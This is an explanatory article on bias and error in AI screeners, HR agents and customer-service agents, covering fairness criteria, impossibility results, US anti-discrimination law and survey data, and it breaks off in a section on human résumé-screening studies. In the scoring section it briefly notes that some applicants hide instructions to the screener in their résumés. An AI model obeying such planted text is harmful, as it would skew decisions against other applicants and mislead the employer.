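# Bias and error in AI agents used for hiring, HR and customer service, and how they are detected before harm

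## Where AI agents act in hiring, HR and customer service

Employers and service companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or help make judgments about people. In hiring, software searches for candidates, reads résumés, scores applicants and conducts first interviews. In human resources (HR), it helps managers rate employees and answers staff questions about leave or pay. Companies also use similar software to deal with customers who want a refund or have a complaint. Much of this software now runs on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or records, with limited human direction.

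These systems can treat people differently by race, gender, age or dialect, and they can make mistakes about anyone. The kind of system and the stage at which it acts determine who has a chance to catch either problem.

### Scoring models, single calls and agents

A scoring model takes a fixed set of information about one applicant and one job and returns a number. The simplest kind counts the words a résumé shares with the job description, giving some words more weight than others. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) rates this method as fairly transparent but poor at capturing meaning, so an applicant who describes a skill in unusual words may get no credit for it. Newer scoring models turn both documents into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. This catches paraphrases but gives recruiters no list of matching words to inspect.

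In a single language-model call, the employer's software sends the model a job description, a résumé and an instruction, and the model returns one answer, such as a score with reasons. The model does not look anything up or take further steps.

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes the usual agent design, ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and action. The model receives a task, calls a tool or another agent, uses the result to choose the next step, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. In hiring, such an agent might search a candidate database, find a gap in someone's work history, search the web for the missing job and then draft a message to that person.

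*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) defines a recruiting agent more strictly than many vendors do. Under its definition, an agent must keep track of the case, observe through tools and adapt its next step to what it finds, so a fixed chain of model calls, even a long one, does not qualify. The paper also separates what a system can do from what its owner permits it to do, which may be to observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, or execute the action. Only six of the 40 representative works it reviews concern agents in this strict sense, and in two of those six the system could contact people itself. None of the 40 shows that a system can safely make the final employment decision.

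The review is selective and doesn't measure how common each kind of system is, but it suggests why so much hiring research concerns scoring models and single calls. That research is also relevant to agents, because an agent that screens applicants has to make the same judgments somewhere in its loop. Here, "screener" means any of these systems when it decides or recommends which applicants go forward.

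### One application, from sourcing to offer

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) uses a job opening for a backend software engineer in its tests of résumé screeners. The job requires backend experience, knowledge of databases and of the interfaces programs use to exchange data, and practice in automated testing.

**Sourcing.** The system receives the job description and returns a list of people who might fit. *xbench* (2025), a set of test tasks for agents, divides this work into deciding which companies, schools and teams to search, finding a person who meets a set of constraints, and completing someone's work history from a name and a few facts. The system can make mistakes before the search begins. In an illustration by Zhao and Wei, an employer would like experience with multilingual work, and the system silently makes it a strict requirement. A recruiter can widen the search,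 but must first suspect that someone is missing from the list.

**Résumé parsing.** When our engineer uploads a résumé, a parser turns it into a structured record of employers, dates, degrees and skills. Researchers have seldom studied this step by itself, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, although everything later may depend on it. A correctly formatted record can still contain errors. Zhao and Wei recommend that a parser mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown, because a system that treats missing information as a "no" will fail people over a badly scanned page. A recruiter who opens the original file can correct the record, as can the applicant if the application form displays it.

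**Scoring or ranking.** The screener now receives the record or the résumé text, together with the job requirements and the employer's screening rules. What it returns depends on how the employer has set it up. Roy and colleagues tested six forms of output:

- a decision to shortlist or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear
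- a choice between two candidates
- a ranking of several candidates

A checklist gives a recruiter separate findings to compare with the résumé. A bare "reject" gives almost nothing to check.

Many employers then apply a cut-off score. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that they may be rejected for scoring below the threshold before a human recruiter can look at their application. Whether anyone can reverse that result depends on permissions. In the arrangement Roy and colleagues describe, an ordinary recruiter may ask for an assessment or an explanation, but only a designated administrator may waive a requirement. Some applicants hide instructions to the screener in their résumés, but the screener should treat résumé text only as evidence.

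**Interview.** *Better Together* (2025) reports experiments with an AI-led interview for real job openings. The system asks each candidate a standard series of questions, adds follow-ups based on the answers, and produces a report on the candidate's skills. Recruiters choose a shortlist, and a hiring manager then interviews those candidates and passes or fails them. People made every choice, but seeing the AI report led recruiters to choose candidates with weaker résumé scores and stronger AI-assessed skills than other recruiters chose.

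A much larger field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, summarised by Zhao and Wei, used a similar division of labour, with human recruiters evaluating the interviews and making the hiring decisions. A recruitment firm received 70,884 applications, mostly for entry-level service jobs, and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to more offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. This supports using AI to interview applicants for such jobs, but provides little evidence about systems that make the hiring decision.

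**Recruiter's review.** The recruiter receives a ranked list of candidates, usually with scores and reasons, and can in principle overrule any of it. In practice, the list influences which candidates get the recruiter's attention. People also tend to see a computer's output as objective and to trust it over conflicting evidence. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) discusses this tendency, known as automation bias.

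Employers buy such systems to save staff time, and that goal works against careful review. In *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, Filatova and Zelenchuk (2025) tested a multi-step screening assistant on 64 real applicants for a Python engineering job, with a person as the final authority. The assistant took 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. Some of that saving presumably comes from people reading less. The ICO observed the same tension among employers. Its *Key findings* places the problem mainly in rejections, because an employer that wants a person meaningfully involved in every decision must also give that person time to consider the applicants it turns down.

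At the offer stage, the hiring manager chooses among the finalists and the company agrees terms with one of them. Software may draft the offer letter. The manager can reject the candidate the system ranked highest, but can hardly choose an engineer whom the parser or the cut-off removed weeks earlier. Zhao and Wei write that early errors "bound what later stages can recover".

### Employees and customers

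An agent that helps rate employees takes records of their work, such as sales figures, completed tasks, customer ratings and colleagues' comments, and produces a summary or a proposed rating. The manager can edit this draft before it affects pay or promotion, and the employee may be able to appeal. Unlike a rejected applicant, the employee is still at work, so later performance can show that a rating was wrong. But the records themselves can be faulty. If customers give lower ratings to staff with a certain accent, even an accurate summary of those ratings will pass on the prejudice.

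An HR agent answers an employee's question by looking up the company's policy and perhaps the employee's own record. If the company permits it, the agent can also file a leave request or change a record. HR staff can correct a wrong answer once they hear of it, but an employee who has no reason to doubt the answer may miss a deadline or give up a benefit.

Customer-service agents more often act on their own. They receive a call or written message, identify the customer, find the order, apply the company's rules and then explain, refund, refuse or hand the case to a person. Each step depends on the one before. Dhanyamraju and colleagues at the business-software company SAP built this dependence into a simulation of 200 specialist agents in fields including HR and customer support. A simulated agent released information only when the request correctly identified the order, customer or piece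 of equipment, and agents often had to get that identifier from an earlier step. An agent that mishears a name early on can therefore refuse a valid claim. A human representative can still correct the error if the customer can reach one.

### How widely organisations use them

Recent surveys show that AI use is growing but give different estimates of its level. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (SHRM, 2026) reports a December 2025 US survey by SHRM, an association of HR professionals. In that survey, 39% of respondents said their HR function used AI, and 27% said it used AI for recruiting. The share using AI in HR was 60% in organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% in those with fewer than 100. These figures are approximate because SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers, and the report gives the number of respondents as both 1,908 and 1,722.

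The US Census Bureau surveys all kinds of businesses, most of them small, and finds far less AI use. Its questions cover 15 business functions, including HR and customer service (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%, and found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure rises to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The most common functions among adopters were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). HR and customer service each rank lower, so no more than about 7% of all firms use AI for HR, and the same limit applies to customer service. Job applicants encounter such systems more often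 than that figure suggests, because large employers receive so many of the applications.

In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. Large language models accounted for 18%. Official figures for agents are older. For *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and 7% of those users had agents, or roughly one business in a hundred. That share has very likely grown since.

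In the same survey, 84% of AI users reported at least some human input or checking, a figure that covers all their uses of AI. Evidence from recruitment gives reason to doubt such answers. UK law treats a decision as solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved, according to the ICO's *Introduction* to the subject. The regulator spoke to more than 30 employers and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many of those who automate recruitment probably make such decisions. Many had assumed that AI only supported their staff, but human involvement was minimal, especially in shortlisting, according to *When the computer says no* by the law firm Blake Morgan. The employers volunteered, so the finding does not show how common the practice is.

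### Bias and error

An error is a wrong judgment about a person. A screener makes a false rejection when it turns down someone who could do the job, and a false acceptance when it advances someone who could not. Bias is a systematic difference, unjustified by the job, in how a system treats groups of people or how well it works for them.

A system can make many errors without being biased between two groups. Suppose a screener rejects 20% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. Its error rate is high, but the same for both groups. Now suppose another screener receives 900 qualified applicants under 40 and 100 over 40, and wrongly rejects 45 of the younger group (5%) and 40 of the older group (40%). Its overall rate of false rejection is only 8.5%, less than half that of the first screener, so an employer who looked only at the average would prefer it despite its much higher error rate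 for older applicants.

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as age, on which the law forbids discrimination. For US employment, Wilson and Caliskan list race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the screener advances. If 200 women apply and 30 advance, their selection rate is 15%. A gap between two groups' selection rates is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the screener is biased, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. Formal fairness criteria handle such differences in different ways.

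US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when a screener gives a résumé a lower score because the applicant's name sounds Black. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate job-related justification. For example, a screener that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment will exclude more women than men where women more often leave work to raise children. If the gap has no bearing on the job, the employer has little defence.

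### Why early rejections are hard to notice

Employers tend to notice false acceptances because the candidate does badly in the interview or struggles in the job. They also bear the consequences, so they have a motive to find out what went wrong. A false rejection produces no such evidence. If 1,000 people apply, 100 go forward and the company hires ten, the company learns how ten people perform. Perhaps 90 of the 900 people the screener removed would have done well, but nothing in the company's records distinguishes them from the other 810. Later checks can repeat the mistake if they count unobserved outcomes as failures, which Zhao and Wei warn against, because the screener's rejections would then look correct by definition.

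Applicants know even less, because a standard rejection message gives no reason and most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too general to tell candidates how employers were processing their information. Applicants also can't see one another's applications, so they can't tell an ordinary rejection from discrimination. Some suspect a pattern only after many rejections, as did the man who sued the hiring-software company Workday in the US. Outside researchers could compare applications, but many of these systems are proprietary, and Wilson and Caliskan point out that independent auditors often lack the access needed to test them.

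## The fairness criteria and where they conflict

A screener can be fair to two groups by one measure and unfair by another, even when nobody disputes the numbers. Researchers have proposed several formal criteria of fairness, and an employer's choice among them determines what the employer counts as bias and how it would correct that bias.

One invented example illustrates all the criteria. Groups A and B each send 1,000 applications for the same kind of job. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300. The screener advances 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

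| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and advanced | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 700 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 50 | 70 |
| Total advanced | 450 | 310 |

In the formulas, G is an applicant's group, Q is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the screener advances the applicant and 0 if not. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the screener advances an applicant in group A, which here is the share of group A that it advances.

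### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The screener fails because it advances 45% of group A and 31% of group B. The lower rate divided by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.69. New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to publish ratios like this.

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. The agency generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If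 groups A and B had each sent ten applicants, with five advancing from A and three from B, the ratio would be 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be luck.

Equalising the selection rates means rejecting more qualified people or advancing more unqualified ones. If the employer still wants 760 people in total, it must take 380 from each group, dropping 70 from group A and adding 70 from group B. If the screener returns only yes or no, the employer has no better way to choose them than at random. About 62 of the 70 people it drops will be qualified. Only 60 of group B's 690 rejected applicants are qualified, so the 70 additions will include about six qualified people. The number of qualified people who go forward falls from 640 to about 584. If the employer instead keeps everyone it has already advanced and adds 140 people from group B, about 12 of them will be qualified. Even raising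 group B's selection rate to 0.8 of group A's takes 50 additions, of whom about four will be qualified. A screener with finer scores would let the employer choose borderline cases and make fewer of these errors.

A more accurate screener doesn't solve the problem. A perfect one would advance 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.6, which is lower than the flawed screener's. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to parity partly because it rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in the outcome, and partly because it permits careless selection. An employer could advance 300 qualified people from group A and 300 unqualified people from group B and report a ratio of 1. Much the same thing might happen without malice if a system is trained on very little data about group B.

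One practical strength of parity is that an auditor can check it without deciding who is qualified, which matters a great deal if the employer's view of who is qualified is wrong.

### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that take qualifications into account. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance in each group:

P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Q = 1, G = B)

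This probability is the true positive rate, and subtracting it from 1 gives the rate of false rejection. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for unqualified people, whose chance of advancing is the false positive rate:

P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Q = q, G = B), for q = 0 and q = 1

The screener meets both criteria because its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10% in each group. A perfect screener would also meet them. Because a system that works well only for the majority would fail them, the criteria give its developer a reason to collect better data on everyone else.

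But a program that advances 40% of applicants by lottery also satisfies both equalized odds and parity. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measures validity, the degree to which a decision follows job-relevant qualifications and nothing else. A valid screener picks the stronger of two candidates. If two candidates from different groups are equally qualified, it abstains or, if it has to choose, picks each group about half the time. Its mistakes should be about as common in one group as in another.

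### Equal precision and calibration

Hiring managers see only the people who get through, and their experience depends on precision, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires:

P(Q = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Q = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Of the 450 people advanced from group A, 400 (89%) are qualified, compared with 240 of 310 (77%) from group B. The screener was equally lenient toward both groups, advancing one in ten unqualified applicants from each, but group B had more unqualified applicants. A manager who interviews both shortlists will find that nearly one in four candidates from group B falls short, compared with one in nine from group A, and may start to trust group B's applicants less.

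Calibration applies the same idea to scores. For every score s, people who receive it should be equally likely to be qualified in both groups:

P(Q = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Q = 1 | S = s, G = B)

If the score is supposed to be a probability, that likelihood should also match the score. Suppose a second screener gives each of the same 2,000 applicants a score of 90, 50 or 10.

| Score | Group A: applicants (qualified) | Group B: applicants (qualified) |
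|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 (360) | 150 (135) |
| 50 | 200 (100) | 200 (100) |
| 10 | 400 (40) | 650 (65) |

It is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the people who score 90 are qualified in both groups, and lower scores match the percentage qualified in the same way. If the employer advances everyone who scores at least 50, 92% of the qualified applicants in group A advance, but only 78% of those in group B do. Precision is also unequal, at 77% for group A and 67% for group B, because a larger share of the applicants who advance from group A scored 90.

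Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, expect accurate scores to produce gaps in error rates when groups differ in their underlying chances of the predicted outcome. Error rates depend on how many people lie far above or below the cut-off as well as on how the screener treats people near it. Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually keep one cut-off for everyone, so that people with the same estimated chance receive the same decision.

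They also warn that calibration by itself guarantees little. A bank could score borrowers only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history, and use the calibrated scores to refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas. Similarly, a hiring screener could give everyone in group A a score of 50 and everyone in group B a score of 30. Both scores are correct on average, but a cut-off of 40 would advance all of group A and reject all of group B, including its 300 qualified applicants.

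### Criteria for individuals

All of these criteria compare group averages, so an individual can suffer an arbitrary decision while the averages match. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start instead from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They define a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are entirely different. For a yes-or-no decision, their condition is:

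|P(D = 1 | person x) − P(D = 1 | person y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two engineers differ by 0.05, their chances of advancing may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary cut-off breaks this condition because two nearly identical people on either side of it have a 100% and a 0% chance of advancing. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by making the decision partly random.

Someone has to supply d, the measure of how similar two applicants are, and nothing in the mathematics prevents that measure from being prejudiced. They must decide, for example, how close a self-taught programmer with six years of experience is to a graduate with four. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision.

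Counterfactual fairness asks whether the same person would have received the same result as a member of the other group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Let D(A) be the decision if the person had belonged to group A, D(B) the decision if the person had belonged to group B, and X everything else the screener can observe. For an applicant who is actually in group B, the condition is:

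P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

In a counterfactual test, it is hard to decide which other attributes should change along with the applicant's group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the test as holding all other attributes constant, as when an auditor changes only the name on a résumé. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only the attributes that group membership did not cause. If an applicant's race affected where her family could live, and her school offered no computing classes because of where it was, her counterfactual résumé might include those classes.

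The narrow version is easy to test by running the screener twice and measuring the flip rate, which is the share of yes-or-no judgments that change. The broad version requires a causal model of how group membership affects people's lives, and researchers can disagree about the model even when they agree about the data. The choice of model is also central to a dispute over whether the broad version adds anything to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that several causal models can fit the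 same data, so a screener with equal selection rates may be counterfactually fair under one model and unfair under another. If Silva is right, selection rates alone cannot establish counterfactual fairness.

### The impossibility results

The conflict between error rates and calibration became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct, and researchers soon proved that such a conflict is unavoidable when an imperfect tool is used on groups that reoffend at different rates.

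Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that are meant as probabilities and set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified people receive the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people receive the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a scoring method can meet all three criteria only if the groups have equal base rates (the same share of qualified people) or prediction is perfect.

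The example is enough to follow the proof. With calibrated scores, adding up the probabilities in a group gives the number of qualified people in it, so the scores must total 500 in group A and 300 in group B. Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y the average score of qualified ones. Under the other two conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, so:

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

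Group B: 700x + 300y = 300

Group A's equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into group B's equation leaves 400x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Prediction must therefore be perfect, with every unqualified applicant scoring 0 and every qualified applicant scoring 1. If group B also had 500 qualified applicants, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including a useless score of 0.5 for everyone.

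The proof doesn't depend on the scoring method, so it applies to human recruiters as well as software. Calibration also rules out parity here, because it requires the average score to be 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, while parity requires the averages to be equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

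false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If a tool has the same precision for two groups with different base rates (the share of each group with the predicted outcome), the definitions of these measures imply that its false positive and false negative rates can't both match across the groups. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to differ in at least one error rate.

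The formula shows what equal precision would require of our screener. One option is to keep the true positive rate at 80% in both groups and raise group B's precision to 89%. The screener could then advance only 30 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 70, a false positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 10% in group A. The impact ratio would fall to 0.60. Another option is to keep both false positive rates at 10% and let group A's precision drop to 77%. Group A's true positive rate would then have to fall from 80% to 34%, rejecting about 229 more qualified people. The remaining option is to accept unequal precision. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in at least some cases where a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, because unequal error rates then mean unequal punishment.

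The formula allows an exception when precision is 100%. The false positive rate is then zero in both groups whatever their base rates, and the true positive rates can be equal. A screener that never advanced an unqualified person and missed 20% of the qualified people in each group would satisfy both equalized odds and equal precision. It would still fail the calibration condition of Kleinberg and colleagues, which also covers the people it rejects, because 17% of those rejected in group A would be qualified, compared with 8% in group B.

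Neither theorem means large gaps in error rates are unavoidable. Chouldechova found that letting precision differ slightly between groups allowed a wide range of error rates. An employer can't use the theorems to excuse a screener that misses 5% of qualified applicants in one group and 40% in another unless it can show that more accurate screening would not narrow the gap.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

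In screening, the most serious harm to applicants is rejecting someone who could do the job, so equal opportunity is the most suitable criterion. To measure it, employers can test the screener on résumés whose quality they already know, or advance a random sample of the people it would have rejected. Selection rates are useful as a warning of possible bias because they require only a record of who advanced and which group each applicant belonged to.

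Comparing groups' success rates is a crude test for bias, because the result can depend on which scores count as success. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had a language model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than white applicants when only a 5 counted as success, but less often when a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and the ratios of success rates alone could not show whether the model was biased.

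Promotion involves fewer places, and the people who lose out are colleagues of those promoted. Hardt et al. give promotion as an example of where equal opportunity could apply. But false positives matter more here than in an early screen, because an undeserved promotion may take a place from a better colleague and leave a team with a poor manager. Equalized odds therefore seems the better standard. Employers may also compare how well promoted people from each group perform, but they should be cautious, since the second screener produced unequal precision even with a single cut-off for everyone.

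For employee ratings, calibration means that a 4 out of 5 reflects the same quality of work in every group. The balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues require that people who do equally good work get the same average rating, whatever their group. These aims can conflict when the evidence is noisy and the groups' averages differ, because a system can keep its ratings calibrated by moving each person's rating toward their group's average. That may be defensible in a forecast, but a rating is supposed to describe what one person did last year, so equal ratings for equal work should come first.

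Customer service differs from all of these because there is usually no fixed number of places. A correct answer for one customer doesn't deprive another of one. The natural criterion is equal quality of answers to the same kind of request:

P(correct answer | request type, G = A) = P(correct answer | request type, G = B)

Comparisons of accuracy between groups need to account for the type of request. If our 2,000 applications were refund claims, with "qualified" meaning valid, the agent would decide 85% of group A's claims correctly and 87% of group B's. It would treat valid claims the same way in both groups, and invalid claims too, so the overall figures would differ only because the groups submit different proportions of each. Equal refund rates would be a poor target for the same reason. Accuracy also doesn't measure the customer's effort, since someone whose dialect the system handles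 badly may get the right answer only after repeating the question four times.

### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

The criteria reflect an older disagreement about what discrimination is. On one view, an employer is fair if it applies the same standard to everyone, whatever the result. On the other, a large gap in results between groups needs a justification, because a standard applied equally to everyone can still exclude people for no good reason.

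The US government has recently moved toward equal treatment. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its guidelines, including those containing the four-fifths rule, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, since an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever its likely intent. In the example, an employer with a ratio of 0.69 could avoid trouble by quietly adding 50 people from group B, although only about four of them would be qualified. Manatt's *DOJ: EEOC’s Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* reports that the opinion would still allow unequal effects to be used to expose intentional discrimination, but would not treat them as a wrong in themselves.

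Defenders of the outcome-based approach can answer that it does not require equal outcomes. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer may keep a selection procedure with adverse impact if it validates the procedure, for instance by showing that the results predict job performance. If two procedures work about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the case behind this doctrine, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held the rule illegal regardless of the company's motive, though a test of intent alone might have allowed it.

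AI makes intent harder to use as a test, because a screener can produce a gap between groups that nobody wanted or noticed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, cited the "inherent biases" that AI hiring tools can contain when she opposed the agency's retreat from disparate-impact cases. For now, the DOJ opinion leaves Title VII and private lawsuits in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026).

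Much of the disagreement depends on why group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B only 300. If the employer created the difference by requiring an irrelevant diploma, the standard is bad, and dropping it would help good applicants from both groups. If unequal schooling created the difference, the dispute is harder to resolve. Supporters of equal treatment can argue that the employer didn't cause the inequality and needs people who can do the work now. Their opponents can argue that an employer who passes the inequality on makes it last longer, because group B will then also lack the work experience needed for later jobs.

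Some researchers take intermediate positions. Dwork and colleagues show how to impose equal selection rates while treating similar people as similarly as possible, and call the result "fair affirmative action". Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour a single standard but accept exceptions for decisions with wider effects, such as university admissions, where a diverse student body may benefit everyone.

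### When the "qualified" label is biased

Equal opportunity, equalized odds, precision and calibration all depend on knowing who is qualified. In practice, that information often comes from past hiring decisions or managers' ratings. If those were prejudiced, a screener can pass an audit based on these criteria and still discriminate.

Suppose 400 people in group B were qualified, but prejudiced managers labelled 100 of them unqualified. The screener learned from these labels, so it advances 80% of the 300 people labelled qualified and 10% of everyone else. An audit that uses the same labels finds that equalized odds holds perfectly. But the screener advanced only 250 of the 400 qualified people in group B, a true positive rate of 62.5%, compared with 80% in group A. A screener that treated qualified and unqualified people the same way in both groups would have advanced 380 people from group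 B instead of 310, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The actual ratio is below 0.8, so the crude four-fifths rule flags a problem that the more sophisticated equalized odds criterion misses.

Kusner and colleagues take this objection furthest. They argue that when group membership affects the outcome, a fair decision should aim only at the part of the outcome that group membership did not cause. This also offers a way around the impossibility results, since the new target has equal base rates by construction. But the employer would need a causal model it could defend, and might have to disregard skills the job requires if an unjust school system helped produce them. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow some effects of group membership to count, but someone must still decide which effects are legitimate.

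Others try to find a better label. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from criminal justice, where arrests for minor drug offences partly reflect where the police look. Arrests for violent crime are believed to be less distorted in this way, so some developers predict those instead. An employer could replace a manager's general impression with the results of a work sample, marked by people who don't know whose it is.

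Castleman and colleagues avoid human ratings of candidates. They take a real job description, generate a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, and then create a second version by adding preferred qualifications or removing required ones, so they know in advance which candidate in each pair is better. This works well for catching clear mistakes, but it doesn't test whether the job requirements are justified. In the Duke Power case, it would have counted the applicant with the diploma as the better one. It is also less useful for comparing candidates with different strengths, who are harder for human recruiters to judge too.

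### Adjusting scores by group

The most direct way to repair a screener that fails a criterion is to change the cut-off for one group. Hardt and colleagues show how to equalise error rates this way without retraining the system, using only the score and the person's group. The second screener, for example, found 92% of qualified applicants in group A and 78% in group B. To lower group A's rate to 78%, the employer would advance only about 63 of the 200 people in group A who scored 50, chosen at random, and would still advance everyone in group B with that score.

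Of two applicants who both scored 50 and are equally likely to be qualified, the one from group B is certain to advance, while the one from group A has about one chance in three. This is disparate treatment because the applicants are treated differently only because of their group. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action, but only under narrow conditions, which ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* summarises. There must be a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, and the measure must be temporary, narrowly tailored and not unnecessarily harmful to other employees.

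The obvious alternative, hiding the trait from the screener, has limited effect because other details can reveal it. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from their teaching applications, the impact ratios changed little, and language models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that ignoring a trait can itself cause harm. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose. In hiring, an employment gap might likewise predict less about women than about men. A model could correct for that only by taking sex into account, which brings back the legal problem.

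Employers have safer options that apply to every applicant. They can drop a requirement that doesn't predict performance, add a work sample that shows skills a résumé doesn't, or compare several equally valid procedures and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. For any of these, employers need to know applicants' groups when they audit the results, but the screener doesn't need that information when it assesses an applicant.

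## Bias by race, gender and age in résumé screening

Economists were measuring discrimination in résumé screening long before employers had language models. In their usual method, the paired test, they send employers applications that differ only in a trait that should not matter, such as whether the name sounds Black or white, and compare the responses. Most research on AI screeners copies this method, so the results for human recruiters provide a baseline.

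### The human baseline

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Because they assigned the names at random, any systematic difference in the responses had to come from the names. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every ten sent, while those with Black-sounding names received about one for every 15, which gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.67. A white-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white-sounding names but had a smaller effect for Black-sounding names.

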